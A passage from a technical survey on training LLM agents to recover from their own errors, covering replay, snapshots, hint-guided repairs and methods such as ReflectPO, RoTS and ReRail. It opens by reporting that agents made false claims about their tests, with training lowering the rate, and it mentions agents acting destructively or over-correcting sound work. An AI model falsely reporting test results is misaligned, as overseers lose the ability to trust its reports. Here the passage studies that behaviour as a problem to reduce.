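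The training changed the targeted behaviour. On new prefixes, the model made false claims about tests in 8.1% of attempts, down from 26.7%, as scored by the Gemini judge, compared with 22.5% for TMax-4B. Some of these habits also matter for recovery. An agent that runs its tests will find more of its own errors, and one that no longer retries a failed command before fixing the cause has learned something about handling failure. But Tian and colleagues didn't test how well the model recovers from a serious mistake.

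Evidence from household chores suggests that learning to avoid errors helps with recovery, but less than practising recovery directly. He and colleagues had several versions of a model continue eight times from each of the 72 mistakes in their ALFWorld experiment. The untrained model completed the task in 8% of attempts. Training only on the choice that would have prevented the mistake raised this to 46%, and also training on the turns after the mistake raised it to 73%. The trained models learned from a teacher's token-by-token grades, so the result may not apply to training that rewards only success.

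### Starting after the error

Li and Cai's own method, ReflectPO, starts attempts from points where the agent has already gone wrong. They first measured how often Qwen3-8B recovers in ordinary runs on two tool-use tests. According to a judge model, 83.7% of the runs contained an error, and the agent later repaired 18.7% of the faulty steps.

ReflectPO looks for two signs of trouble in a set of eight runs of the same task:

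- **Diverging runs.** Some runs are identical up to a point and then split. ReflectPO looks for splits where the later rewards differ most, and takes the lowest-scoring run.
- **Loops.** An agent repeats the same two actions and gets the same two results as before.

The harness then restores a snapshot of the environment from the end of the bad stretch. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, writes a hint about what to check or change, and the harness adds it to the latest tool result. In the workbook, the hint might suggest comparing the column headers with the email. The agent continues to the end of the task, and its new actions receive the advantage

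(reward of the new attempt − reward of the original run) / σ

limited to between −1 and 1, where σ is a measure of how much rewards vary across the batch. An attempt that succeeds where the original failed therefore gets a positive score, and one that fails again gets zero. Li and Cai delete the hint before updating the model, so that it learns to take the same corrective actions without one.

Qwen3-8B scored 45.4% overall after training with ReflectPO, compared with 39.6% before training and 41.3% after Reinforce++, the reinforcement learning method that ReflectPO builds on. About half of the lead over Reinforce++ comes from a better way of assigning credit within ordinary runs, and the rest comes from the recovery attempts.

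Recovery improved only slightly. The agent repaired 2.5 percentage points more of its faulty steps than with Reinforce++, which had barely changed the repair rate. Roughly four in five errors still went unrepaired. The agent also made fewer errors, and the remaining ones may have been harder to fix. In one successful repair, a user wanted a budget limit worth 20,000 renminbi. The agent entered 20,000 in a field for dollar amounts, then detected the mistake and replaced the figure with the converted amount, 2,857.14.

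Snapshots can also let the model choose its own restart points. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPROUT*, save a coding agent's entire disk after every turn, together with the matching conversation. If both of the first two attempts at a task fail, the model reads the test results, picks promising points in the failed runs and writes a new turn for each one. It then continues without further help, and training removes the feedback that guided the choice. The table shows the percentage of tasks that Qwen3.8-27B solved:

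| Training | SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7% | 37.2% | 49.4% |
| GRPO | 74.5% | 33.6% | 39.3% |
| SPROUT | 84.3% | 40.7% | 64.0% |

SPROUT beat GRPO by an average of 13.9 points and took 39.5% less time per training step. Part of the gap comes from GRPO making the model worse on two of the three tests, but SPROUT also improved on the untrained model on all three. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from better recovery, because the chosen restart point may be before the mistake, in which case the model practises making a better decision and has nothing to repair.

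### Environments that don't replay exactly

A command can return different output when rerun because the time has changed, a program uses random numbers or a website has been updated. MiRL's exact-match rule guards against this, but it also rejects harmless differences, such as a new timestamp. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) describes a less strict check that uses 26 rules, fixed in advance, to mask details such as timestamps, temporary file paths and memory addresses before comparing outputs. It then drops a run at the first remaining mismatch.

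The strictness of the check affects which failures become training data. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) examined replays of failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Under a strict comparison, two ways of rebuilding the state differed in 26 cases. Only four of these led to a confirmed difference in the final database or test result, and one more was not measured. A strict check can therefore discard many usable states. But a looser check is also risky, because continuing the runs exposed differences in hidden state that the original checks had missed.

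During replay, Prefix Sampling puts the new tool outputs into the history, so the agent's context should match the rebuilt environment even where both differ from the original run. Zhu and colleagues saw no restoration failures specific to replay, but the original error might not recur if the replay differs from the original run.

Exact replay also favours short prefixes. Suppose each command has a 97% chance of returning the same output. A prefix of 10 commands then passes the check 74% of the time, compared with 33% for 36 commands and 5% for 100. The training data would contain almost no errors from late in long tasks, although agents need recovery most on long tasks.

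The rerun check may also remove some kinds of error more than others, and Tian and colleagues acknowledge that it may bias the data. After the check, only four of MiRL's eight misbehaviours had enough prefixes left to measure how often the trained model repeated them. Killing processes without checking their identities was not among the four, perhaps partly because process numbers tend to change between runs. A model trained on the remaining states would get less practice with networks, timing and running services, where real faults are common.

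Snapshots avoid these problems because nothing has to run twice. SPROUT saves only the disk, which is enough because its harness forbids background processes, but this means the agent can't practise repairing a server that has to keep running. Saving memory too takes more space. *BunshinRL* (2026) reports that each copy of a running desktop adds about 1 gigabyte with a standard tool and half that with its own method, so a group of 16 would need 8 to 16 gigabytes. Speed is less of a problem, since *DeltaBox* (2026) describes restoring a sandbox within milliseconds.

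### Failures that go out of date

Saved failures become less useful as the model changes, as failure prefixes do in maths. The updates remain sound, though, because the current model generates all the actions it learns from. MiRL collects its prefixes once, before training. Prefix Sampling takes them from recent attempts, and Fission-GRPO keeps failures in a stack and uses the newest first.

Zhang and colleagues tested how often Fission-GRPO needs corrective updates, which train the model on failures. Accuracy stayed stable when these updates came every few steps and fell when they became rare. This fits the idea that fresh failures are better for training, but rarer updates also mean less practice on recovery, so the experiment can't separate the two causes.

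An attempt that starts from a saved failure can also fail, and the new failure can be used as another starting point. Fission-GRPO makes this optional. *Self-ReSET* (2026), which trains models to recover from their own unsafe reasoning, rules it out because errors could compound until the starting points no longer resembled anything the model would reach by itself.

### Actions that can't be undone

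Replay is risky when an action affects something outside the test environment. If a saved run includes sending an email, rebuilding it 16 times could send 16 emails. *Belayer* (2026), a system for restoring interrupted training runs, avoids blind replay because repeating an action may duplicate its lasting effects. Restoring a local snapshot doesn't unsend the email. *Planarian* (2026) proposes snapshots that also cover the state of remote services, including those with no built-in way to save it. Simulated services are safer for training, but they may leave out some consequences that make real mistakes hard to repair.

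Other mistakes leave the agent with no way to complete the task. *Executable Prefix Values* estimates where this happens by running up to 24 continuations from a state. It calls the state a point of no return if the upper confidence limit on the success rate is below 15%. The label applies only to the agent tested, since a better agent might still recover.

GRPO provides no training signal from a state where every attempt fails, so for irreversible mistakes it is better to start episodes just before the error. For example, an agent about to delete the only copy of a file can still learn to make a backup first.

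## Training on verified repairs of agents' own failures

Reinforcement learning from a saved failure works only if the model sometimes finds a repair by itself. If it never does, researchers can give it advice about the mistake or hand the saved state to a stronger model until an attempt succeeds.

### From a failed run to a training example

In the workbook example, researchers would rebuild the state at step 6 or later and tell the model that step 6 put March's sales in February's column. Once an attempt passed the check, they would delete this advice and fine-tune the model on the repair, masking the loss on everything before it.

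Agent-R, an early method of this kind, used tree search to collect good and bad runs and built examples of revision from the failures, according to the survey *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025). Three systems from 2026 take the same general approach but differ in whose mistakes they use and who repairs them.

| | RoTS (Bu and colleagues) | ReRail (Hu and colleagues) | ReTerm (Xie and colleagues) |
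|---|---|---|---|
| Model in training | Qwen2.5-VL, 7B and 32B | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Qwen3.5-9B |
| Source of the failures | Three other agents | Six agents, including the model in training | The model in training |
| Point of takeover | A step that a language model picks | 0 to 25 steps after the root cause | The end of the failed attempt |
| Author of the repairs | Qwen3-VL-Plus | The model in training, with a teacher as fallback | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
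| Advice | The likely error and how to fix it | Increasingly specific hints | A general procedure for recovery |
| Check | Language models judge runs and steps | A program checks the final state | The task's own tests |

Only ReTerm relies entirely on the trained model's own failures. RoTS and ReRail use mistakes that agents made on their own, but often these agents were not the model being trained. The RoTS data contain no mistakes by Qwen2.5-VL.

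Advice can make successful runs much easier to collect. *RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026), which trains agents to analyse satellite and aerial images, compared 100 runs per task with and without a hint based on hindsight. On two tasks, the agent never succeeded without the hint but succeeded in 57% and 52% of runs with it. The effect was smaller for RoTS, where Bu and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-Plus on damaged desktop states. The model completed 42.9% of tasks unaided and 46.1% with a diagnosis and advice, perhaps because it was already fairly good at recovering.

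Advice can also be wrong, so checking each repair matters. In *MAGMA-GEN*, Bernat, Grard and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to choose a robot's next skill, such as picking up an object or closing a door. A larger model, the coach, read failed runs and proposed different actions. The researchers restored the simulator to the same state, tried each proposal and kept it only if the robot then got further. Of the proposals, 54.5% passed. A model trained with this check recovered from 26.25% of injected failures, compared with 5.00% for a model trained on the coach's unchecked proposals.

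The same study suggests that the mistake should stay in the training run's history. Bernat and colleagues adapted an earlier method that replaces each failed run with a repaired one, so the error never appears in the training data. The resulting model succeeded on more tasks than one trained on an expert model's ordinary runs (12.9% versus 7.3%), but it recovered from errors less often (5.0% versus 12.5%). The recovery test had only 60 tasks, so that difference amounts to about four or five tasks.

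### How RoTS finds errors and repairs

RoTS stores all the runs of a task in a tree, where each node is a screenshot and each branch is an action. An agent first attempts the task four times, and a language model judges which attempts succeeded. Each of the 32 search rounds that follow can add one run to look for new mistakes and another to try to repair an old mistake, which gives up to 68 runs per task for each of the three agents.

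To find new mistakes, the search goes back to successful runs and looks for states where the agent could easily have slipped. The agent proposes several next actions at each state, and a critic model marks each one right or wrong. If r is the share of right actions, the state's fragility score is

(1 − r) + c√(ln(V₀ + 1) / (V + 1))

Here V is the number of times the search has explored from this state, V₀ is the same count for the previous state, and c is 0.25. The first term favours states where mistakes are likely, and the second favours states the search has rarely explored. If three of four proposed actions are wrong and V₀ is 3, an unexplored state scores 1.04. After three explorations it scores 0.90, so the search may move elsewhere. The search then replays the recorded actions up to the state with the highest score and lets the agent continue from there.

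To repair past mistakes, a language model compares a failed run with neighbouring branches, where a different action on the same screen may have worked. It picks out likely errors and writes advice for each. In one run, an agent finished changing a computer's language settings but then removed English from the list. The model advised restoring English because removing it wasn't part of the task. Another model, the recovery actor, followed this advice and completed the task.

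Bu and colleagues train the model on single steps rather than whole repairs. The model learns to produce each step's reasoning and action from the task, the history and the current screenshot. In one example, an agent has typed "5.5" into an image editor's hue field without selecting the old value, leaving "55155.9". The training target consists of an explanation of the mistake and an action that selects the whole field, so that the next entry will replace its contents.

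In RoTS, critic models discard the steps they judge wrong and keep the rest, which can include repair steps from runs that failed the task. The critics agreed with people on about 89% to 91% of steps, so some of the training steps are probably wrong. In this respect, RoTS verifies repairs less strictly than ReRail and ReTerm, which keep only repairs that pass a check of the finished task.

The final training set has 800,000 steps, including 80,000 reflective steps, in which the agent recognises and corrects an earlier mistake. Bu and colleagues put the cost of generating the runs at about $48,100. On GUI-RobustEval, their takeover benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter model completed 49.7% of tasks at depth 0 and 33.2% at depth 5. OpenCUA-32B, an agent of the same size, completed 45.5% and 25.9%.

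The trained model completed 47.4% of OSWorld tasks from a clean start, compared with 3.9% for the untrained model. Much of this increase must come from general skill at using a desktop, because nine tenths of the training steps are ordinary. The smaller experiments, which each used 100,000 training steps and the 7-billion-parameter model, are better evidence about recovery.

### Comparing sources of errors

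One of these experiments compared agents' mistakes with people's. The human data came from AgentNet, a collection of desktop demonstrations that includes some of the demonstrators' mistakes and written reflections on them.

| Ordinary steps | Reflective steps | Awareness | Success after an error | OSWorld success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 human | None | 15.6% | 10.4% | 15.3% |
| 90,000 human | 10,000 human | 17.2% | 11.5% | 16.1% |
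| 90,000 human | 10,000 RoTS | 26.6% | 19.5% | 18.8% |
| 90,000 RoTS | 10,000 RoTS | 32.1% | 22.1% | 21.4% |

Replacing the human reflections with the same number from RoTS raised success after an error by 8.0 points and OSWorld success by 2.7 points, or about ten of its 369 tasks. Bu and colleagues attribute the gain to the RoTS reflections matching agents' errors more closely. This is plausible, since people who know what they want to do mostly make slips such as misclicks and typos.

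But the two kinds of reflection also differ in other ways. Hu and colleagues note that AgentNet's reflections compare only the screenshots before and after each step, so the errors it captures are ones that show up within one step. For RoTS, Qwen3-VL-Plus also carried out the repairs and rewrote the reasoning. The experiment shows that RoTS reflections are better training data than AgentNet's, but not how much of the advantage comes from who made the mistakes.

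Another experiment varied how RoTS collected its runs, keeping the budget similar and the share of reflective steps at 10%. With independent attempts alone, the model succeeded after 12.1% of errors. Adding only the search for fragile states raised this to 14.4%, adding only advised repairs raised it to 18.1%, and adding both raised it to 22.1%.

Injected faults can be useful alongside natural ones. When Bernat and colleagues injected execution failures, such as failed grasps, while collecting data, recovery rose from 14.17% to 26.25%. But their recovery test also used injected failures, so the training closely resembled the test.

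### How much recovery data to include

More practice on mistakes isn't always better. Bu and colleagues varied the share of reflective steps while keeping the total at 100,000:

| Share of reflective steps | OSWorld success | Tasks solved in all four runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.1% | 8.0% |
| 5% | 19.2% | 12.2% |
| 10% | 21.4% | 14.1% |
| 15% | 20.4% | 13.1% |
| 20% | 18.6% | 11.5% |
| 30% | 14.8% | 7.8% |

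A 10% share worked best, and a 30% share did worse than none. A small share also made the agent more consistent. The number of tasks it solved on every attempt rose proportionally more than its average success rate.

A likely cause of the drop at 30% is that the model learned to expect mistakes too often and began to "correct" work that was fine. Bu and colleagues call this over-reflection. In their example from OSWorld, an agent mistook a shopping page that had not finished loading for the wrong page and went back twice, although it could have continued from where it was. A lack of ordinary practice probably doesn't explain the drop, because the model still trained on 70,000 ordinary steps, while another model reached 19.4% with only 50,000 steps of all kinds.

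The paper doesn't report how often this happens at each share, so the explanation is untested. The best share may also differ for other models and tasks. The baseline is uncertain too, because another table gives 18.5% rather than 17.1% for a model without reflective steps. Compared with 18.5%, a 20% share brings no real benefit.

### Long workflows with known answers

RoTS depends on language models to decide where a run went wrong. In Hu and colleagues' ReRail, a program compares each run with known correct values. They began with the 184 tasks in MyPCBench, the simulated personal computer. A language model rewrote each task as a graph of operations, such as looking up a record, adding figures or creating an event, and specified the data that each operation reads and writes. A program then executed the graph on a fresh copy of the computer and recorded every correct intermediate value as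 the task's "gold lineage". After automatic checks, 135 tasks remained.

They joined tasks where the result of one could replace a value stated in another. For example, an instruction to order ten trophies might become an instruction to order one for each award category in a document. An agent that miscounts the categories will then order the wrong number of trophies. The 477 resulting workflows, 377 of them for training, have a median of three source tasks and 22 operations.

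Six agents attempted the workflows, and ReRail compared each failed run with the gold lineage to find the root cause. It then rebuilt the computer's state at takeover depths from 0 to 25. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the model in training, tried to finish the task from each state with up to three levels of hint:

| Hint | What it adds | Example for the workbook |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | The erroneous step | Step 6 contains a mistake |
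| Level 2 | The conflicting evidence | The email gives these as March's figures, but the column is February's |
| Level 3 | The affected data | The sales rows in the February column need restoring |

The model got eight attempts at each of three hint levels, starting with the vaguest. If all 24 failed, a teacher model got one attempt with the most detailed hint. ReRail kept the first continuation that passed the final check. Starting with the vaguest hint leaves more of the diagnosis to the model, so the repair is more likely to include tracing the error.

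Hu and colleagues left the hints out of the training examples and also removed information in the repairs that came from the hints. Without this second step, a model might learn to announce that February's rows were wrong before looking at them.

The automatic verifiers miss some errors. To test them, the researchers changed intermediate values in the workflows and reran the workflows. In one batch of 17,857 changes, 6,394 altered the final outputs or stored data without triggering any verifier, and were detected only by direct comparison with the correct values. The researchers discarded workflows where the verifiers and the comparison together missed more than half of the changes. But their stated rule for accepting a repair uses only the final verifier, so some accepted repairs may contain mistakes.

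The finished training set has 8,577 trajectories with an average of 60 steps, and 67.5% of them involve more than one application.

### Recovery at different takeover depths

Each cell in the table gives the model's score before training, then its score after. The test states come from the untrained model's own failures in workflows that were not in the training set.

| Takeover depth | Awareness | Rubric score | Pass@3 |
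|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.8% / 41.5% | 8.4% / 14.3% | 1.2% / 4.7% |
| 5 | 21.4% / 37.0% | 6.5% / 18.5% | 0% / 3.5% |
| 10 | 23.9% / 38.6% | 4.2% / 17.4% | 0% / 2.7% |
| 15 | 18.5% / 34.2% | 2.1% / 18.1% | 0% / 1.8% |
| 20 | 14.3% / 30.8% | 4.6% / 13.8% | 0% / 0% |
| 25 | 15.6% / 29.0% | 3.9% / 14.3% | 0% / 0% |

Training raised awareness by 13 to 17 points at every depth, and the trained model did more of each task correctly but rarely completed one. Hu and colleagues report an average Pass@3 of 1.9%, which means the model fully recovered from about 11 of the 571 states, and it fully recovered from none at depths 20 and 25.

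The trained model did better on failures by stronger agents. From states where Kimi-K3 had gone wrong, it reached a Pass@3 of 16.6% at depth 0, compared with 11.6% for Kimi-K3. It was still ahead at depth 10 but behind at depth 20, where it reached 15.2% compared with Kimi-K3's 23.1%. On failures by EvoCUA-32B, it led at every depth up to 15.

Hu and colleagues conclude that the learned recovery transfers across agents. But their comparison doesn't include the untrained Qwen model on the same states, so it doesn't show how much of the success came from training. The trained model recovered from Kimi-K3's failures more often than from Qwen's, probably because Kimi-K3 had usually done more of the rest of the task correctly before the takeover.

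### Recoveries compared with successful runs

Training on recoveries also helped when the agent started with no inherited error. On MyPCBench, the model's Pass@3 was 9.2% before training and 24.5% after it. On Odysseys, a set of tasks on live websites, it was 24.1% before and 34.9% after. The Odysseys result is better evidence of general improvement, because the researchers built the training workflows from MyPCBench tasks.

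Hu and colleagues trained the same model on an equal number of tokens from successful runs to test whether the recoveries mattered or any practice on these workflows would have helped. The recovery scores below are averages over the six takeover depths on Qwen's failures.

| Measure | No training | Successful runs | Recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness after takeover | 19.9% | 23.6% | 35.2% |
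| Rubric score after takeover | 5.0% | 10.7% | 16.1% |
| Pass@3 after takeover | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| Clean-start Pass@3, MyPCBench | 9.2% | 13.8% | 24.5% |
| Clean-start Pass@3, Odysseys | 24.1% | 28.4% | 34.9% |

Training on recoveries worked better than training on successful runs on every measure. Successful runs produced about a quarter as much gain in awareness and about half as much gain in the rubric score. Awareness is therefore the clearest effect specific to training on recoveries, while much of the gain in the rubric score comes from getting better at the tasks in general.

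Training on successful runs did not make the model worse at noticing errors either, and its awareness of them rose slightly. Bang and colleagues found that agents with extensive task-specific training gained less from an instruction to go back, and suggested that training only on forward progress may weaken recovery. There was no sign of that here, though the model had only a single round of fine-tuning.

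Hu and colleagues describe the control data as successful executions of the training workflows but don't say which agents produced them. The untrained Qwen model solved only 9.2% of the shorter source tasks, so many of the successful runs probably came from stronger agents or from easier workflows, but Qwen produced most of the recoveries itself. A model may learn more readily from text it could have written itself, which would give the recoveries an advantage. A fairer control would have Qwen complete the workflows from a clean start with the same hints, number of attempts and fallback teacher.

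The clean-start gains may be consistent with RoTS's finding that a 30% share of reflective data does harm, even though every ReRail example contains a recovery. RoTS counts individual steps, and in a ReRail example, a few steps may correct the error while the rest finish the task. The share of reflective steps could therefore be much smaller than the share of reflective trajectories.

ReTerm did not include a control that used successful runs. Fine-tuning on about 6,000 repairs raised the model's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 20.2% to 25.8%. Xie and colleagues then continued with reinforcement learning, starting a fifth of the rollout groups from the final state of the model's own recent failed attempts. The success rate rose to 34.8%, compared with 28.0% for standard GRPO. Most of the gain came after the model moved from a teacher's repairs to its own. However, except for mistakes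 in using commands, the model recovered from at most 32% of the errors in each of the five categories that the researchers examined.

### What the teachers contributed

These methods depend on a stronger model to different degrees. In ReRail, the teacher made 3,350 attempts, so it wrote at most 39% of the 8,577 examples, and Qwen wrote at least 61% with the help of hints. The exact split is unknown because Hu and colleagues don't report how many of the teacher's attempts passed.

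The teacher's examples may matter out of proportion to their number. They cover only states that Qwen had failed to repair in 24 attempts with hints, so they are probably the hardest cases in the set. The paper doesn't name the teacher, but it estimates that each teacher attempt costs $1.41, the same as a takeover by GPT 5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8.

RoTS and ReTerm took all their advised repairs from stronger models. A student can still outperform its teacher, because the researchers keep only the better steps. RoTS-32B completed 47.4% of OSWorld tasks, while its teacher, Qwen3-VL-Plus, completed 35.2%. In recovery, the student and teacher were almost level, at 33.2% and 33.5% on GUI-RobustEval at depth 5, and the teacher noticed more of the errors.

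### Short repairs and 60-step examples

Bu and colleagues also tested whether short repairs are enough. They limited the number of steps from the error state to task completion in the reflective data, while keeping the total amount of data the same.

| Longest repair in training | Success after an error | OSWorld success |
|---|---|---|
| No reflective data | 12.1% | 18.5% |
| 2 steps | 15.5% | 19.5% |
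| 5 steps | 20.7% | 21.1% |
| 7 steps | 21.5% | 21.3% |
| No limit | 22.1% | 21.4% |

Repairs of up to five steps gave 86% of the improvement in success after an error. This is good evidence for short practice on tasks of this kind, but the test is also short, because the agent takes over no more than five steps after the mistake. The limit on repair length counts every step until the task is complete, so it also selects errors near the end of a task. The result is therefore little evidence about an error at step 6 of 200, where most of the work remains even after a quick repair.

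ReRail covers longer delays, but its examples average 60 steps, about 16 times as long as those in GUI-Reflection. That average appears to include the inherited history, so the part that the model learns to produce is shorter, though Hu and colleagues don't report by how much. Starting at a mistake saves the steps before it, but each continuation still has to run to the end of the workflow because the verifier checks only the finished result.

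Hu and colleagues found that practice from a mistake to the end of a long workflow improves awareness more than practice on successful runs. They did not vary the length of their examples, so their results don't establish whether a five-step repair, cut off before the task is complete, would teach the same thing about an error that stays hidden for 17 steps.

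## Whether the learned recovery carries over to long tasks

Most of the methods so far start an agent at or near a known mistake. In real use, an agent starts at the beginning of a task and makes its own mistakes. Short-episode training is worthwhile if it makes an agent more likely to finish longer tasks, and if it does so because the agent repairs more of the errors that arise naturally.

### What a fair test needs

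Suppose researchers want to know whether five-step repairs in spreadsheets help an agent produce a 200-step quarterly report. A fair test has several requirements:

- Two copies of the same model get equal training budgets. One practises on short recovery episodes and the other on ordinary complete runs. The budget includes the cost of finding the errors and any help from a stronger model.
- The test tasks are longer than any training episode and of a kind that the training left out.
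- Every test run has a clean start, with no inherited error.
- The researchers count the errors each agent makes and the errors it repairs.
- Both agents get the same step limit, and the researchers try more than one limit.

*MAGMA-Bench* (2026), a test for robots, shows one way to choose the test tasks. It sorts tasks by length into five bands, from 10–15 successful actions up to 66–90, and measures each task's length on a version without failures. It also keeps one family of tasks, packaging, out of the training data.

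Counting repairs separates recovery from error avoidance, but the count can mislead when episodes start without errors. If an agent has learned to avoid easy mistakes, its remaining mistakes are harder to fix, so its repair rate may fall even as its skill improves. Researchers would therefore also need to test both agents from the same set of saved failure states.

The ReRail experiment comes closest to meeting these requirements. It matched the number of training tokens, and the model trained on recoveries also did better from clean starts. But the training continued to the end of long workflows, so the experiment didn't test short practice, and the researchers measured recovery only after takeovers. The Fission-GRPO study reported recovery in complete runs, but on fairly short tool-use tasks.

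### Recovery learned through ordinary reinforcement learning

An agent may also learn to recover without special episodes. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on complete tasks, rewarded them only for the final result, and then compared each model's decisions before and after training.

Two settings allowed single decisions to be scored exactly. In DeepCoder-MT, a model writes a program, sees the unit test results and revises it, up to ten times. Each action's score is the share of tests the program passes. In FrozenLake, a model finds its way across a grid, and a program calculates the value of each move assuming the model plays perfectly afterwards.

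The researchers collected states from the middle of runs, half of them from the untrained model and half from the trained one. In each state, both models proposed 16 actions, and the researchers compared the average scores. They repeated this in states that followed an injected error. In FrozenLake, the error was a random move that lengthened the route to the goal. In DeepCoder-MT, a smaller model edited the program so that it passed fewer tests. These are the results for the model with 4 billion parameters:

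| Measure | DeepCoder-MT | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary states where the trained model chose better | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| States after an error where the trained model chose better | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Success from error states before training | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Success from error states after training | 38.5% | 51.3% |

Training on complete tasks thus improved the model's decisions mainly after errors. This makes sense if the model often made mistakes during practice and earned its reward only by recovering from them. The trained model also tended to make worse decisions than the untrained one early in a run and better ones later, after mistakes had time to build up.

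The reversal between ordinary and error states is stronger evidence of learned recovery than the higher success rates, because a model that is better at the whole task will also finish more often from an error state. But the injected errors test recovery only mildly. The FrozenLake model can see where it is, and a DeepCoder-MT model gets test results after each attempt, so neither has to trace a hidden error back through a long history. Zhu and colleagues describe the error states as proxies.

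A smaller test used errors the models had made themselves. The researchers took 191 partial runs from BFCL, the tool-use benchmark, each containing a failed tool call, and gave each model one action to correct it. The trained model succeeded in 41.4% of cases and the untrained one in 27.2%. In one example, the trained model removed an argument the tool didn't support, while the untrained one repeated it.

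Ordinary reinforcement learning can therefore teach some recovery without a special curriculum, though it doesn't always. In the ReflectPO experiments on tool use, ordinary training barely changed the share of faulty steps that the agent repaired. To show that starting from saved failures helps, a method needs to beat ordinary training with the same budget, since beating the untrained model may only show that practice of any kind helps.

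### Success that depends on spare turns

These models need enough turns to use the skill they learned. Zhu and colleagues gave models between a quarter and all of the normal turn limit, and told them how many turns remained. The table shows the share of tasks that the 4-billion-parameter model solved at least once in eight attempts. BudgetMix is a change to the training, explained below.

| Task and training | 25% of turns | 50% | 75% | 100% |
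|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder-MT, none | 34.0% | 43.5% | 47.3% | 48.3% |
| DeepCoder-MT, GRPO | 29.2% | 48.0% | 56.0% | 59.0% |
| DeepCoder-MT, GRPO with BudgetMix | 38.1% | 54.3% | 60.5% | 61.2% |
| FrozenLake, none | 30.3% | 49.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |
| FrozenLake, GRPO | 28.7% | 55.1% | 68.1% | 72.4% |
| FrozenLake, GRPO with BudgetMix | 37.6% | 61.1% | 72.0% | 73.5% |

GRPO raised success by nearly 11 points in both settings when all the turns were available, but with a quarter of them, the trained model did worse than the untrained one. At the tightest limit, the trained 8-billion-parameter model trailed the untrained one by 11 points on DeepCoder-MT. These programming problems can still be solved with few turns, because a model could in principle submit a correct program on its first turn.

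The quality of single decisions also fell during training. On DeepCoder-MT, the average reward for complete runs rose by 0.331, while the average score of single actions, measured on a fixed set of states, fell by 0.097. Part of the decline might be harmless, because a programmer may submit a rough draft to see which tests fail, and such a draft scores badly even though it is useful. But quality also tended to fall in FrozenLake, where that explanation doesn't apply because the score already accounts for what a move makes possible later.

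An agent that has learned to act carelessly and fix things later will do well at programming but is a poor choice for irreversible work such as bank transfers. Zhu and colleagues raise the same concern about financial and database operations.

BudgetMix addresses the problem by varying the turn limit during training. For each task, it draws a limit at random from ten values between 10% and 100% of the normal maximum and tells the model the limit. A run that doesn't finish within the limit gets no reward. Compared with ordinary training, this raised success by 7.5 points at a quarter of the turns, 5.3 at half and 4.0 at three quarters, averaged over the four benchmarks, both model sizes and three training algorithms. At the full limit, success was about the same or slightly higher, and the quality of single decisions no longer fell.

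Many BudgetMix episodes are short, and they did not hurt performance on the longest runs, which is mildly encouraging for short practice. But the training also included runs at the full limit, and none of the tests exceeded that limit. Short BudgetMix episodes are also whole tasks with less time to finish, and they train the model to waste fewer turns, while short recovery episodes train it to recover from mistakes.

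### Practising from error states in simulation

In *Replan for Error Recovery*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) report results separately for short and long tasks. They trained a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters to direct a robot arm in a simulated workspace. At each turn, the model picks up an object, places the object it is holding, moves the arm to its home position or signals that the task is finished.

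The benchmark ERR-Bench has 1,503 test cases. A third start at the beginning of a task, a third partway through, and a third just after an injected error. In each injected error, an object is in the wrong place, the arm is blocking the camera's view, or something the task requires is missing.

The model first learned from recorded examples, including recoveries, and then practised through reinforcement learning. A checker gave each state a score,

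q = progress − penalty

and part of the reward for picking up or placing an object came from the change in q. In one task, the robot has to put a Rubik's cube in a wooden box and a knife in a steamer. Putting the cube in the steamer adds a penalty of 1. Taking it out removes the penalty, so the model gets credit for the repair at once and doesn't have to wait for the end of the episode. A deliberate mistake earns nothing extra, because the loss from the mistake cancels the gain from repairing it.

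Wang and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning without the error states to see what those states contributed. A long task here has more than ten subtasks.

| Training | Short tasks completed | Long tasks completed | Injected errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded examples only | 24.1% | 13.8% | 42.5% |
| Reinforcement learning without error states | 35.0% | 15.0% | 39.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with error states | 38.9% | 29.4% | 65.5% |

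Practice from error states added 4 points on short tasks and 14 on long ones. We would expect this pattern if recovery matters more as tasks get longer. But both groups include cases that start with an injected error, and the published results for long tasks don't separate these from cases that start without one.

Another reported measure, strict success, allows a rough separation. It requires the model to finish the task without grasping an irrelevant object or misplacing anything. Including error states in the practice raised strict success from 14.2% to 20.9% overall, and from 11.6% to 22.2% in the cases that started with an error. This implies a rise from about 15.5% to 20.3% in the remaining two thirds, so practice on errors also helped in cases that started without one. However, a model that misplaces the cube and then repairs the mistake still fails the strict test. The gain of nearly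 5 points therefore comes from making fewer mistakes or finishing more of the flawless runs, and does not show how often the model repaired its own errors.

ERR-Bench also doesn't test whether recovery learned on short tasks carries over to long ones. Wang and colleagues trained across the whole range of task lengths and set each episode's turn limit according to the number of target objects. The training had therefore already covered the lengths of the new tasks used for testing.

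The result also depended on the reward. When the researchers replaced the turn-by-turn rewards with a single reward for the episode's outcome, success over all tasks fell to 10.9%, below the 19.0% that the model had reached by training on recorded examples. Success on long tasks was 7.5%. Zhu and colleagues taught recovery with outcome rewards alone, but in this robot setting such rewards weren't enough after 200 updates.

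Trials on a physical robot included a small number of recoveries from naturally occurring problems. While the fully trained model was in control, the arm blocked the camera's view of a target 47 times, and the model moved the arm home to look again in 37 of those cases. The model trained only on recorded examples never did so in 50 such events. The skill carried over from simulation to a real arm, but it is a simple one, because the correct response to a blocked view is always the same.

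### Recovery demonstrations that barely changed ordinary success

The results of a second robotics study, *LIBERO-Recover* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), look less favourable. The researchers collected failures from six robot-control models working on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, and turned them into 2,178 test scenarios at four levels of difficulty. At the first level, the robot only has to try again. At the fourth, it has to clear away something that its own mistake put in the way. All of the six models they evaluated scored zero at the fourth level on the most varied set of tasks.

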